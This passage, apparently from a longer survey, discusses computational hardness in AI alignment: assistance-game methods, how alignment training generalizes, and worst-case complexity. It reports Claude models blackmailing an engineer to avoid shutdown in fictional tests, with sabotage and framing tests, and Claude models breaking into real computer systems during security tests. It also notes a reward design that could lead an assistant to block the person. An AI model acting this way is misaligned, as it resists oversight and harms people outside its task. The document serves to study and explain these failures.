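| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

PPO probably failed because the rewards were too noisy to learn from. They depended partly on the person's actions, and early in training the assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

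AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so most of the computation takes place before the assistant is deployed. But the network needs a memory of earlier moves. Without one, the assistant made no net progress on the house.

An assistant's performance also depends on the model of the person used to train it. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with search. Working alone, it built 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the people.

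With this model, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert, much as language models learn from examples of good answers, reduced them only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which they argue is hard to apply here because people would have to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

Finally, 16 people each built a house alone and with three different assistants, in varying orders. They rated the helpfulness of an expert human assistant at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

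This is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals doesn't by itself make assistance impractical. The houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. A blueprint of random blocks would have no such pattern, and the method isn't guaranteed to work on unusual houses. Nobody has calculated the best possible score, so we can't tell from the experiment how close AssistanceZero comes to it.

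### One round of reasoning

AssistanceZero needs a lot of training in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a method that needs much less computation, for games in which the person's next action can reveal her whole goal. A robot is corrigible, in the paper's sense, if the person can get it to pursue her goal whatever it believes at first.

Their example shows how an ordinary robot can fail this test. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third block, then the robot adds a fourth. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%.

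A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Someone who wants A would start at the side, and someone who wants B would be equally likely to start in either place. If she builds at the side, the probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it builds on top and completes B. If she builds on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes it by building at the side, so neither move gets her A.

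The new method works like this:

1. For each goal, calculate what a person who ignored the robot would do.
2. Calculate how a literal robot that sometimes chose at random would respond to each of her actions.
3. For each goal, find the action that would earn the most with that robot.
4. If no two goals share an action, treat each action as a signal for its goal and respond with the best action for that goal.

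With moderate randomness, the imagined robot copies a block at the side 34% of the time and a block on top 12% of the time. A person who wants A then earns an average of 0.68 points by starting at the side and −0.24 by starting on top. If she wants B, she earns an average of 1.32 by starting at the side and 1.76 by starting on top. She therefore starts at the side for A and on top for B, which lets the real robot infer which shape she wants and complete it.

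The number of steps is proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|, which is only 125 for five goals and five actions each for the human and the robot. This assumes the robot already knows how valuable each pair of actions would be if it knew the goal. Finding those values requires solving an ordinary MDP for each goal, which can take a very long time when the state has 60 features.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the result is optimal for the whole game, not just the next step, if every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. The algorithm checks both conditions and reports when they fail. These conditions are very restrictive, because each goal needs at least one action to itself. The Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and only some 20,000 actions, so it falls far outside the guarantee.

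The proof also assumes that the person signals perfectly. If she instead chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's average score, she builds at the side 71% of the time when she wants A and 39% when she wants B. Seeing a block there raises the robot's probability of A only from 20% to 31%, so the robot builds the wrong shape when she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the two-shape game for many starting probabilities and levels of consistency. They did not test it with people, so it is unclear whether people would choose these signals.

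### When the experimenters know the reward

The experimenters knew the true reward in all three projects, because it came from a recipe, a blueprint or a target shape. The same was true of the earlier hidden-goal trials, but in the heart transplant study the researchers could only estimate a utility from people's answers.

Knowing the reward matters most for AssistanceZero, because it learns to predict blueprints by comparing its guesses with the real ones. Nobody has a comparable record of what a person wants from life or from a long project. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on written descriptions of tasks instead. One model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing unless it also fooled the judge. This seems better than rewarding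 whatever pleases the user, but the judge's mistakes would become part of the reward.

### How alignment training generalizes

Large language models show what happens when developers can't write down the true reward. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and compared several kinds of additional training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

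| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. It still worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. A model trained on cases like the tests can therefore get a low misbehaviour score on them and still misbehave in other situations.

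Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training used ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using software tools on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

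Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Alignment training therefore seems able to generalize well for problems researchers can already measure.

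### Wrong objectives or too little computation?

The blackmail cases don't look like failures caused by running out of computation, where a good action exists but the system can't find it in time. The acceptable option was simply to follow instructions and let the shutdown go ahead. In one sample that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but put its assigned goal first. Three million tokens of advice and a change to the AI's name both affected how often the model misbehaved, although neither changed how hard the planning was.

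The same seems to be true of more serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Breaking into those systems took considerable skill, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the incidents.

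PPO failed in Minecraft for a different reason. The reward was correct, but PPO couldn't learn a good policy from it. A better algorithm largely solved the problem.

This comparison can show that hard planning problems did not cause particular failures, but it can't show how common such failures are. Researchers mostly test situations where they already know the right action, because otherwise they couldn't score the answer. If a system overlooks a better plan that nobody else can find, researchers will not record a mistake. Poor generalization may also reflect a shortage of data, which is closer to the lower bounds on the number of samples needed than to NP-hardness. For example, the Claude 4 models had seen almost no safety examples involving tools, and more computing time during a test would not have supplied them.

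The two kinds of failure may also become harder to tell apart. Researchers could rule out a planning problem in the blackmail cases partly because the model had written down its reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators will therefore increasingly have to examine a model's internal activity to learn whether it missed a harmless option or rejected it.

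## Do worst-case proofs bear on real AI systems?

Almost every hardness proof about value alignment concerns the hardest inputs of a given size, which an AI system may never encounter in practice. The hardness could therefore be an artifact of how theorists formalized the problem. But people want capable systems to behave well in unusual situations too, so it could also be a real obstacle. Which view is right depends on the theorem.

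### Worst cases and typical cases

Worst-case analysis measures an algorithm's performance on the hardest input of each size, while average-case analysis gives every input a probability and measures average performance. The two can differ enormously, as with the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network contains a clique of a given size, meaning a group whose members are all friends with one another. Suppose each pair among 1,000 people tosses a fair coin to decide whether to be friends. The chance that any 300 of them form a clique is far less than one in 10¹³⁰⁰⁰, so a program that always answers "no" when asked whether such a clique exists is practically never wrong.

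People don't choose their friends at random, though. If 300 employees of one company have all befriended each other, the program gives the wrong answer. An average-case result is reliable only if the probabilities it assumes are accurate, and nobody knows the probabilities of the situations a household robot will meet.

The hard instances in a particular proof are often contrived. The hidden-goal proof relies on a cook who acts on coin tosses, and the reward-design proof relies on an astronomically large MDP. But strange inputs in a proof don't show that ordinary inputs are easy. To show that, someone has to work out what ordinary inputs have in common, then either prove that it makes the problem easy or measure how well an algorithm does on them. The Minecraft experiments provide such measurements for houses.

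Unless P = NP, every fast method for solving an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) explains why. If a method failed on only finitely many inputs, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and have the program check the table first. The program would then solve the problem exactly and still be fast. Infinitely many failures can still be rare, however. There are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million.

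Rare failures matter much more when something searches for them. Suppose a robot compares a million plans and scores all of them correctly except one harmful plan, which it mistakenly scores highest. The robot will choose that plan every time if it picks the highest score, compared with about once in a million times if it picks at random.

Attackers also search for inputs that make a system fail. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that if NP problems are hard in the worst case even for randomized algorithms, then for every fast program for satisfiability problems, another fast program generates inputs on which the first often errs. The second program has to be tailored to the first and needs more computing time, and its inputs are logical formulas rather than everyday situations. Still, worst-case analysis seems the right tool wherever an attacker or a strong optimizer helps to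 choose the inputs.

### When one part of the problem is small

Many NP-hard problems become easy when a particular quantity, called the parameter, is small. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with two problems that each have a buffet version.

In the first case, each guest will eat only two of n = 1,000 dishes, and the robot wants a menu of k = 10 dishes that feeds everybody. The method for inferring which ingredients a cook likes works here too. The menu must include at least one of each guest's two dishes, so the robot picks a guest who isn't yet fed and tries adding each dish separately. Ten such choices give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 menus. The running time is roughly 2^k·n, or about a million steps, which takes a millisecond at a billion steps per second.

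The second problem is to find a clique of 10 among 1,000 people. Trying every group takes up to n^k = 10³⁰ steps, or about 32 trillion years at the same speed.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where f is any computable function of the parameter k and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. The first problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Theorists generally assume that the clique problem isn't, and Molter compares the role of this assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], to that of P ≠ NP.

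This is surprising because each problem can be translated into the other. A clique of 10 people corresponds to a menu with the other 990 dishes, so the fast method for menus would have to consider up to 2⁹⁹⁰ possibilities. The translation preserves NP-hardness but turns a small parameter into a large one. An NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't establish whether a problem stays hard when some parameter is small. Proving that it does requires a reduction that also keeps the parameter small.

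Keeping a parameter small doesn't make every alignment problem tractable. For example, minimizing an assistant's worst-case regret is NP-complete even if the person never has more than a fixed number of acceptable actions.

A parameter that is small in ordinary life may also grow as a system's influence widens. Cooking dinner probably involves only a few steps that can affect whether a guest comes to harm, so a judge can test every combination of them. Managing a city's food supply could involve far more such steps.

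### Is "good enough" easier?

Several hardness proofs no longer apply if near-optimal behaviour is acceptable, as it is for a task like making dinner. But van Rooij and her colleagues warn that lowering the standard doesn't always make a problem easier, and that changing the type of input sometimes helps more. Variants of 3-SAT illustrate both points.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether all constraints can hold, with three conditions in each | NP-complete |
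| The same, but be right only 51% of the time on every input | Still believed hard |
| Satisfy 87.5% of the constraints, with three different variables in each | Easy |
| Guarantee noticeably more than 87.5% of the best possible number | NP-hard |
| Decide whether all constraints can hold, with two conditions in each | Easy |
| Satisfy as many constraints as possible, with two conditions in each | NP-hard |

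Being right 51% of the time on every input is a higher standard than it sounds. If a fast program met it, the majority answer from about 6,800 runs would be right 95% of the time. This works only if the margin above 50% is fixed in advance, a condition the paper leaves out.

The 87.5% comes from choosing every value at random. A constraint with three conditions fails only if all three fail, which happens one time in eight. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that guaranteeing noticeably more is NP-hard, even when all the constraints can be satisfied at once. How hard it is to find a "good enough" solution therefore depends on the threshold, as with the 63% limit for assistance games.

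The exact problem is easy when each constraint involves only two conditions. Many household rules have this form. For example, "if the hob is on, the fan is on" means that the hob is off or the fan is on. A robot that has to satisfy thousands of such rules at one moment can quickly satisfy them all.

"Approximate" also has two meanings, because an answer can score nearly as high as the best one or resemble it. The greedy menu for a buffet feeds at least 63% as many guests as the best menu, but the two menus may have no dish in common.

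Van Rooij and colleagues prove that finding an answer similar to the exact one is often as hard as finding the exact one. For example, the robot that watches a cook finish her dinners looks for the most probable set of ingredients she likes. If there are 100 ingredients and a fast program always finds a set that differs from the most probable one in at most three places, then the most probable set is among the 166,751 sets within three changes of the program's answer. The robot could quickly calculate how probable each of them is and pick the best, which would solve the NP-hard problem exactly. So unless P = NP, every fast program sometimes gets more than three ingredients wrong, and the same argument works for any other fixed number.

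Probabilities can be just as hard to approximate. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* criticizes cognitive scientists who assume that the brain avoids intractable calculations by estimating probabilities roughly. Suppose, for example, that a robot hears an alarm and wants to know how likely it is that a set of 20 randomly set switches caused it. The alarm sounds if the switches satisfy every constraint of a 3-SAT problem, or if an independent fault occurs, which has a probability of one in a trillion. If the constraints can all be satisfied, the switches satisfy them with a probability of at least about one in a million, so the probability that they caused the alarm is at least 99.9999%. Otherwise, it is 0. The same construction works for larger problems if the fault is made rarer as switches are added, so even a method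 that only guarantees an estimate within 0.4 of the true probability would solve 3-SAT.

This case is also contrived, because the alarm almost never sounds. It shows that approximate inference needs some helpful structure in the problem, and that a modeller can't assume the structure is there.

### Guarantees for optimal assistants

Van Rooij and colleagues have a more basic objection to calling a method approximate. A psychologist might propose that people compute some function f, discover that f is intractable, and add that people use a heuristic. But the heuristic computes a different function, so the theory makes contradictory predictions on inputs where the two functions differ.

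This complaint is about explanations, and an engineer can use a heuristic that no theory explains. But it also applies to safety guarantees. Suppose someone proves that an optimal assistant always lets a person switch it off, and a developer then builds an efficient assistant that is only roughly optimal. The proof doesn't cover situations where the two assistants act differently, and perhaps nobody knows which situations those are.

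The best response is to prove something about the efficient method itself. Fern and colleagues did this for their one-step rule, proving that its average number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. Nayebi's result on corrigibility also allows for imperfect planning. These results show that a method can have a guarantee without being optimal. But AssistanceZero, the most capable of the assistants built for these games, has neither kind of guarantee.

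Running many heuristics and using the best answer may not avoid worst-case hardness either, because picking the best answer can itself be hard. Suppose a robot has 50 fast methods and, on every input, at least one of them is right. It can run all 50 quickly. If it could also pick out the right answer quickly, it could solve the whole problem quickly, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. Developers who generate 50 answers and let a judge choose among them can run into the same difficulty.

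### Competence and alignment

Perhaps the best argument against reading too much into these theorems is that they limit competence as much as alignment. If hardness proofs predicted failure well, capable AI systems would not exist. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP, yet chess programs beat every human on the ordinary board. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, but AI systems still make useful plans.

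This difficulty is somewhat reassuring, because a robot that can't find the best plan for the cook's goal will also struggle to find the best plan for a harmful goal. But a harmful plan doesn't have to be the best, and it only has to work once, while a safety team may have to rule out every harmful plan.

Two problems can be equally hard in theory but differ greatly in difficulty in practice, because heuristics improve where people can score their results. A chess program learns from every loss, and a programmer soon notices code that doesn't run. But if a robot misjudges what the cook wants and she politely thanks it anyway, the mistake goes unrecorded and can't be used to improve the robot's heuristics.

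The contrast between alignment and competence isn't perfect. Researchers can measure some alignment problems, such as the ten that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied, and competence at a ten-year project is very hard to score. The important factor seems to be whether anyone can recognize a good result, and recognizing one is more often a problem for alignment than for competence.

Lower bounds on questions and messages can also matter more for alignment than for a task like chess. A chess program has all the rules from the start, but a robot that serves a cook needs information that only the cook has and that no amount of computing can supply. These bounds are often small, though. The bound on questions about combinations of features is exponential, but it assumes preferences without any pattern, which a person could hardly remember.

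### The tractable cognition thesis

Goal inference is NP-hard in general, yet people infer one another's goals every day, often within seconds. They also apply their values to new situations without exhausting themselves. The methods they use therefore can't require astronomical amounts of computation.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned this observation into a principle in her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, and a 2008 paper. Her tractable cognition thesis holds that because brains have limited space and time, only functions that are tractable to compute can describe what minds do. One version defines "tractable" as polynomial time. Another allows fixed-parameter tractability, so a mind can handle an NP-hard problem as long as the relevant parameter is small in the situations it meets. Stenseke's moral tractability thesis applies the tractable cognition thesis to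 ethics.

The fixed-parameter version seems more plausible than the polynomial version, since a brain never faces inputs of unlimited size. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of experimental evidence, describes several cases in which the polynomial version fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks' computational complexity didn't match how difficult people found them.

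A theorist who finds that a model of some mental ability is intractable can try to save it by adding that people only behave as if they computed the function it describes. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because something in the brain would still have to produce the right answers in a realistic time. They recommend changing the model instead, and proving that the new one is tractable. Their example is the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who rejected the idea that a rational person draws every sound conclusion from their beliefs, and required only some of those conclusions.

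Applied to alignment, the thesis implies that there is a tractable description of how people use their values. A formalization in which using human values is intractable therefore probably misdescribes what people do. A cook who decides to make tea doesn't first prove that no sequence of crate movements would get her to the cake. If a theorem shows that her choice is hard to justify as the best possible one, it may be sensible to conclude that she never aimed for the best possible one.

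But a tractable description can exist without being the one theorists have formalized, and it may be very hard to find. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories of how minds stay fast. In the first, people make the best use of limited thinking time; in the second, they have a toolbox of simple heuristics that suit their surroundings; and in the third, the mind consists entirely of specialized modules. All three theories hold that evolution produced the efficient design. Rich and colleagues formalized the problem that evolution would have to solve in each case and proved that it is intractable, which means the theories had moved the difficulty from thinking to evolution.

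Similarly, training can do most of a machine learning system's computation in advance, as it did for AssistanceZero. A fast assistant may exist even for a task much harder than building houses, but developers would still have to find it.

These are also worst-case proofs, and evolution did produce people, so its search was feasible. Developers also have an advantage over evolution because they can observe people who already have human values and read what those people have written.

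The thesis is also limited to what people actually do, including their mistakes. A tractable description of the cook's behaviour would include her habit of serving dinner an hour late. If alignment means acting on what she would want after correcting her mistakes and thinking through all the consequences, nothing guarantees that working this out is tractable, because no human mind has ever done it.

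### Five questions about a hardness result

1. How does the theorem measure size? A running time that is polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the length of a page of rules. The growth of the input during the reduction matters as well. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give a formula for this. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into an input of size s^b, it rules out only running times noticeably below 2^(L^(1/b)) for inputs of length L, assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis described under question 4. For an input of a million symbols, this expression is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ when b is 2, but only about 16 when b is 10. Theorems of this kind describe growth, so neither number is a prediction, but the second gives little reason to worry.

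2. Does it rule out exact answers or approximate ones as well? If it covers approximation, the next thing to check is whether "close" refers to the reward or to the answer itself. A robot can earn 99% of the possible reward while being wrong about most of what the cook likes, and this becomes important when circumstances change.

3. Does it concern the worst case or a typical one? Some lower bounds hold on average. If a cook is equally likely to want any of 1,000 dishes, a robot that asks nine yes/no questions can be right at most 51.2% of the time, however cleverly it chooses them. A worst-case bound needs an additional argument that the bad cases will occur, for example because an attacker or an optimizer looks for them.

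4. Which unproved assumption does it need? The exponential time hypothesis failed in October 2026, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since refuted it again in an 18-page paper with a simpler argument. As Computational Complexity points out, the consequences that theorists drew from the hypothesis may still be true. Many of them need only a small change. Brunner and colleagues recover slightly weaker versions from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for general satisfiability problems of length L. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Molter recovers others from FPT ≠ W[1].

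5. Does it burden alignment more than competence? One test is to imagine that the robot has a goal of its own. The larder problem is just as hard if the robot wants the cake for itself. The hidden-goal problem disappears, because the robot knows what it wants, but it returns as soon as the robot has to predict a customer or outwit a rival whose goal it can't see.
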